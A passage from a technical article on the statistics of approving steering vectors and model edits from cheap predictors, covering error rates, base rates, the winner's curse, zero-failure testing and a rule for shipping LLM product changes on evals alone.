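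The check has to cover every step from the intervention to the behaviour. In Pinto's tests, the vector reached the agent's late layers almost intact, and someone who checked only that would have expected the chat settings to carry over. To check lens accuracy as a predictor, an engineer would need to confirm on the agent's own prompts that the vector still promotes the intended tokens, and then that those tokens still lead to the intended action.

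If the mechanism is uncertain, an engineer can instead validate the predictor again in the new setting, with the formula and cutoff fixed beforehand. Existing data will rarely be enough. To locate a midpoint, Pinto required at least five strengths in each setting, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. The data behind the July version contained 25 combinations of model, behaviour and layer with several strengths in both settings, but only one met this rule. Results from new sweeps would also apply only to the agent format the engineer tested, since the format seems to have moved the midpoint.

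## Turning a predictor into a decision rule

Even a predictor that works in a new setting gives an engineer only a score. The engineer still has to choose a threshold for acting on that score and estimate how often acting on it will be a mistake, and a correlation isn't enough to do either.

### From a correlation to an error rate

Suppose an engineer approves every intervention with an above-median score, hoping for an above-median effect. If scores and effects follow a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, the share of approved interventions whose effect is below the median is

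share wrong = arccos(r) / π

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. For r = 0.86 this gives 17 per cent. It gives 33 per cent for r = 0.5, and still 10 per cent for r = 0.95.

Real decisions rarely depend on the median, and the error rate depends heavily on what counts as success. On Gemma-2-2B, where Billa found a rank correlation of 0.86, 12 of the 24 concept families pass the suggested lens-accuracy cutoff of 0.1. Billa doesn't say how large an effect must be to be useful, so the table below shows the published results under three possible minimums.

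| Smallest useful rise in the target's probability | Families that reach it | Approved families that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9 of 24 | 3 of 12 |
| 0.05 | 7 of 24 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.10 | 5 of 24 | 7 of 12 |

The same correlation is compatible with an error rate of 25, 42 or 58 per cent. These rates are very uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval around the 42 per cent rate (5 out of 12) runs from 15 to 72 per cent. On this model, the cutoff would therefore have been a poor replacement for testing, though it worked well for triage.

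### Base rates

The error rate among approved interventions also depends on the share of candidates that work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates work, and the predictor has a sensitivity of 80 per cent (it approves 80 per cent of those that work) and a specificity of 80 per cent (it rejects 80 per cent of those that fail).

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 240 | 60 |
| Fails | 140 | 560 |

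Of the 380 approved interventions, 140 fail, or 37 per cent. A reader who saw only "80 per cent accurate" would probably expect 20 per cent. If b is the share of candidates that work, the general formula is

share of approved that fail = (1 − b)(1 − specificity) / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b)(1 − specificity)]

Of the attempts the same predictor approved, 67 per cent would fail if the base rate were 11 per cent, the lowest success rate that Fan and colleagues measured, and 46 per cent would fail if it were 23 per cent, the highest. If 30 per cent of candidates work, specificity would have to rise from 80 to about 98 per cent, with sensitivity unchanged, for only 5 per cent of approved attempts to fail.

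AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The best AUROC that Khan and colleagues report for neighbour density and their other weight-based measures is 0.82. If the scores of easy and hard features form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 74 per cent each. With a base rate of 30 per cent, 45 per cent of the approved features would then fail.

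### The top scorer is usually lucky

Engineers often want only the best of many candidates. Picking the one with the highest score creates a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025) explains that extreme estimates are more likely to be selected, even when noise produced them.

Suppose 100 steering vectors have true effects that average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A quick test estimates each effect with an error that also has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 27.7 points, but the vector behind it will have a true effect of only about 18.9. The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average:

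shrunk estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Here k is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5, and 10 + 0.5 × (27.7 − 10) gives the 18.9.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by not picking the best vector. In this example, the winner's estimate differs from its true value by 8.9 points. The best of the 100 vectors would typically have a true effect of about 22.5, so the engineer loses 3.7 points by not picking it. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor corrects the forecast but can't reduce that loss, because the ranking stays the same.

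Shrinking estimates by different amounts can change their ranking. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in experiments at Meta, where the changes that teams choose to launch tend to have inflated estimates. Its method adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment. In steering, an estimate from 20 graded answers should shrink more than one from 500, so a vector with a slightly lower estimate based on many more answers could move ahead.

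A regression line fitted to past interventions already includes this shrinkage if the new candidates resemble the old ones, so shrinking its forecasts again would make them too pessimistic. Whichever forecast an engineer uses, the most reliable correction is to retest the winning intervention on new prompts.

### How many approved cases to test

Before a predictor replaces testing, someone has to show that the interventions it approves rarely fail. The simplest design is zero-failure testing, which comes from engineering. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 5 per cent and n = 59, that is 4.8 per cent. So if 59 approved interventions all work, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 cases without a failure.

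A single failure considerably increases the number of cases the test needs. A table in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) gives a demonstrated reliability of 95.1 per cent for 60 cases with no failures, but only 92.3 per cent for 60 cases with one. With one failure, reaching 95 per cent takes between 90 and 100 cases.

Only approved cases count towards the total. The predictor in the base-rate example approves 38 per cent of candidates, so an engineer would have to score about 155 to get 59 approved cases. The cases also have to be independent. Even if all 12 families that Billa's cutoff approved had steered well, the failure rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent.

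A good predictor can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 per cent, it has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. That gives developers a reason to adjust the cutoff until the predictor passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned their systems to pass. The 59 cases are good evidence only if the developers fixed the cutoff before seeing them.

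A useless predictor can also pass when failures are rare. Only 77 of Yang and colleagues' 21,919 single ROME edits made GPT-2-XL collapse, so 59 edits chosen at random would include no collapse 81 per cent of the time. If 59 approved edits caused no collapse, an engineer could correctly conclude that collapse is uncommon among approved edits. The engineer would have to test rejected edits as well to find out whether the predictor had helped to avoid it.

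### Setting the cutoff from the costs

Let p be the probability that an intervention with a given score works, estimated from past interventions with similar scores. Let F be the cost of approving one that fails and G the cost of rejecting one that works. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and rejecting has an expected cost of pG. If those are the only options, the engineer should approve when

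p > F / (F + G)

The cutoff is 50 per cent if a false approval is as bad as a false rejection, and 95 per cent if a false approval is 19 times as bad.

The engineer can usually also run the full test, which takes effort T. If the test is always right, the engineer should approve without it only when p is above 1 − T/F, and reject without it only when p is below T/G. For example, if a test takes one hour of work, a false approval loses the equivalent of 100 hours and a false rejection loses 10, the engineer should approve untested interventions only when p is above 99 per cent, reject them only when it is below 10 per cent, and test everything in between. For a safeguard against help with weapons, F could be thousands of times T. The score would then have to indicate a failure rate of well under 0.1 per cent, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 approved cases without a failure.

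Skipping a test often saves little. Billa estimates that the Linear Accessibility Profile needs about a thirtieth of the compute of a sweep of all the layers in a 32-layer model. But an engineer could compute the profile and then steer only at the layer it recommends. That takes about 2.1 passes through the model instead of 32, or about a fifteenth of the compute, and it includes a real test. Billa's tests took only about five minutes per concept family, and few people would accept a 42 per cent failure rate to save that time.

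The comparison changes for behaviours that appear only in long answers, where a test also involves several strengths and a grader. Fan and colleagues' predictor is meant for that situation, but it first needs training data, for which they generated responses at 45 strengths for 7,500 prompt-concept pairs. Their method uses fewer tokens than a simple search upwards from the lowest strength, and the difference is about 17 per cent of the tokens needed to try every strength. At that rate, an engineer would have to search for strengths on roughly 45,000 new pairs to recover the tokens used for the training data, although a smaller training set might do nearly as well.

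### Schultzberg's rule

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify researcher Schultzberg (2026) works out a complete rule of this kind for companies that build products on language models. They score each change to a product, such as a new prompt, with an automatic test called an eval. Before releasing the change, they may also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and compares the results. The rule is for deciding when the eval is enough without an A/B test.

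The running example is a customer-support agent. The eval judges whether the agent's replies resolve a sample of customers' problems correctly. The outcome that matters is whether real customers' problems stay resolved for seven days, without a human taking over. The rule has four steps:

1. Collect past changes of the same kind, each with an effect on the eval and an effect in an A/B test. Each change is one case, however many replies or customers it involved. This makes the rule an application of trial-level association.
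2. Estimate how the true effects vary together, after subtracting the measurement noise from both variances. In the running example the squared correlation between true effects is 0.6, but noise would make it look like 0.24.
3. For a new change, use its eval result to calculate the probability that its real effect has the wrong sign.
4. Ship the change if the probability of no benefit or harm is below a chosen limit, such as 10 per cent. Drop it if the probability of a benefit is below that limit. Otherwise run an A/B test.

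If true effects follow a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, steps 3 and 4 reduce to a formula. Let a be the average effect of past changes on the eval, b their average real effect, and C the covariance between the two. Let A be the variance of the true eval effects plus the noise variance of the new eval. A change that moves the eval by x has an expected real effect of

b + (C/A)(x − a)

and the variance left around that forecast is

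v = variance of true real effects − C²/A

The smallest eval effect that justifies shipping is then

s* = a + (z√v − b) × A/C

where z is 1.28 for a limit of 10 per cent. Schultzberg takes the name for s*, the surrogate threshold effect, from medicine. In the running example, a is 0.5 percentage points, b is 0.05, A is 5, C is 0.465 and √v is 0.216, so

s* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465 = 2.94

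The company ships changes that raise the eval by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. A change that raises it by 2 points still has a 19 per cent chance of having no benefit or doing harm, so the company runs an A/B test on it.

Although the true correlation in this example is 0.77, the rule ships only 14 per cent of changes and drops 6 per cent, leaving 80 per cent to test. With a true correlation of 0.95, it would still leave more than half to test. Halving the eval's noise also helps, lowering the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

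Doctors use the same idea when planning trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* advises researchers to base a trial's target effect on measures of how good the surrogate is, such as the surrogate threshold effect. The thresholds can be demanding. In *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, the hazard ratio for disease-free survival had to be as low as 0.46 in a small trial, or 0.66 in a large one, to predict a significant gain in overall survival. A drug in the small trial would therefore have to cut the rate of relapse or death by more than half. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical forerunner of Schultzberg's probability calculation, which finds the smallest observed effect on a marker at which the chance of harm stays below a set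 level.

### How the rule performs

The formula's guarantee holds only if its averages and variances are right, and a company has to estimate them from a limited history. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5 per cent limit on the share of shipped changes that had no benefit or did harm. With histories of 100 past changes, the average rate was 3.3 per cent. But a company has only one history, and the rule exceeded the limit in 20 per cent of the simulated histories of that length, 13 per cent of those with 200 past changes and 6 per cent of those with 400. The worst rate in the whole experiment was 16.8 per cent. Apart from the studies of SAE features and Fan and colleagues' 150 concepts, no published test of a steering predictor has 100 independent concepts with a varied history of this kind.

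Schultzberg then tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. He used one headline change from each of the 183 tests that remained after exclusions. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The real outcome was how many readers clicked.

The ratings were almost useless for predicting clicks. The squared correlation between true effects on ratings and on clicks was 0.023, even though both measurements were fairly precise. The threshold for shipping was 134 points, which no headline can reach on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test under the rule.

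The rule shipped no changes, which is the right result when a predictor is poor. This was an easy case, though, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a vague headline may well attract more readers. Schultzberg had set aside half of the click data to check any changes the rule shipped, so that half went unused. Nobody has yet shown on real data that the changes this rule ships stay within its error limit.

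### When the judge reverses the sign

Evals often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can be worse than noise. Suppose a change to the support agent raises the share of good replies from 63 to 65 per cent, and the judge passes 90 per cent of good replies and 5 per cent of bad ones. If those rates are the same for old and new replies, the measured improvement is 1.7 points instead of 2. This does little harm as long as the judge shrinks every change by the same factor.

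Now suppose that the new replies have an unfamiliar style, and the judge recognises only 87 per cent of the good ones. The pass rates become

old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 per cent

new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 per cent

A real gain of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. To correct the estimate, the company needs people to label a sample of replies from both versions so it can measure the judge's accuracy on each.

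Steering is especially prone to this because it changes the style of the text as well as its content. Khan and colleagues compared their phrase-matching program with an independent judge at eight steering strengths. The two agreed on 78 per cent of all answers, but on only 60 per cent at strength 10 and 50 per cent at strength 20, where much of the text was repetitive nonsense. Each strength had only about 20 answers, so these figures are rough. Still, a program that works tolerably on normal text but no better than chance on strongly steered text will distort any comparison between the two.

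### Failures that the rule hides

Once a company starts using the rule, it stops collecting the evidence that could prove the rule wrong. In the running example, the company A/B tests only changes with an eval effect between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large gains on the eval stop helping customers, perhaps because developers have learned to write prompts that score well with the judge, nobody will notice, because the harmful changes ship without a test and results from the remaining tests look much as they did before.

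Schultzberg simulated a failure of this kind. The company considered 150 changes in each period and shipped about 19 of them based on the eval alone. After the failure began, 31 per cent of the shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, about three times the promised limit. A statistical alarm monitoring the remaining A/B tests went off in only 1.7 per cent of the simulations.

The remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would have shipped anyway. With audits of 40 per cent of those changes, the same kind of alarm detected the failure in 96 per cent of simulations, typically within three and a half periods. Forty per cent is a lot of testing, but a lower share would take longer to reveal the problem. The audits need to be chosen at random, because if engineers audit only the changes that worry them, the results are weak evidence about the ones they trust.

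An engineer who uses lens accuracy to approve steering vectors can audit that rule by fully testing a random share of the approved ones. In this field the audit can usually come before release, since the full test requires only prompts, not real users. Testing a random sample of the rejected vectors would also show how many good ones the predictor rejects.

### Which assumptions hold for steering and editing

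Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the old ones. A company testing product changes has to hope that next month's changes resemble last month's. Researchers screening a dictionary of 16,000 SAE features can make the assumption true by drawing 200 features at random, steering with each of them, and applying the resulting rule to the rest of the dictionary. The assumption stops being true if they apply the rule to another model, another steering method or an agent.

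A rule can also exceed its error limit if it is fitted to different kinds of intervention together. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of change, one with a squared correlation of 0.72 between eval and real effects and the other with 0.02. A rule fitted to both, with an error limit of 5 per cent, had an error rate of 10.6 per cent on the second kind. Steering vectors and weight edits should therefore have separate rules, and so probably should single-word answers and traits such as honesty.

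The rule also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. In Schultzberg's simulations, when the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true squared correlation of 0.60 looked like 0.98, and the error rate rose above the 10 per cent limit. In steering, this assumption is easy to meet by computing the predictor and the outcome on different prompts.

A rule based only on the sign of an effect is too lenient for most steering, because a refusal vector that raises refusals by 0.1 points has the right sign but is worthless as a safeguard. The engineer can correct for this by subtracting the smallest useful effect from b in the formula. In the support example, requiring an actual gain of at least 0.2 points raises the threshold from 2.94 to 5.10. Side effects would need separate thresholds. For edits, the average effect may be the wrong quantity to predict, since nearly every edit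 succeeds and the main risk is the rare edit that ruins the model.

The assumption of a bell-shaped distribution is the least likely to hold. Steering effects tend to cluster near zero, which causes the floor effect, and the rest form a long tail. Schultzberg tested a similar case by drawing one change in five from a second group with a weaker link between eval and outcome. The estimated correlation was still about right, but 26 per cent of the shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, when the limit was 10 per cent. An engineer with data like Billa's would do better to skip the formula, fix a cutoff in advance, and count the failures among approved interventions in a fresh random sample.
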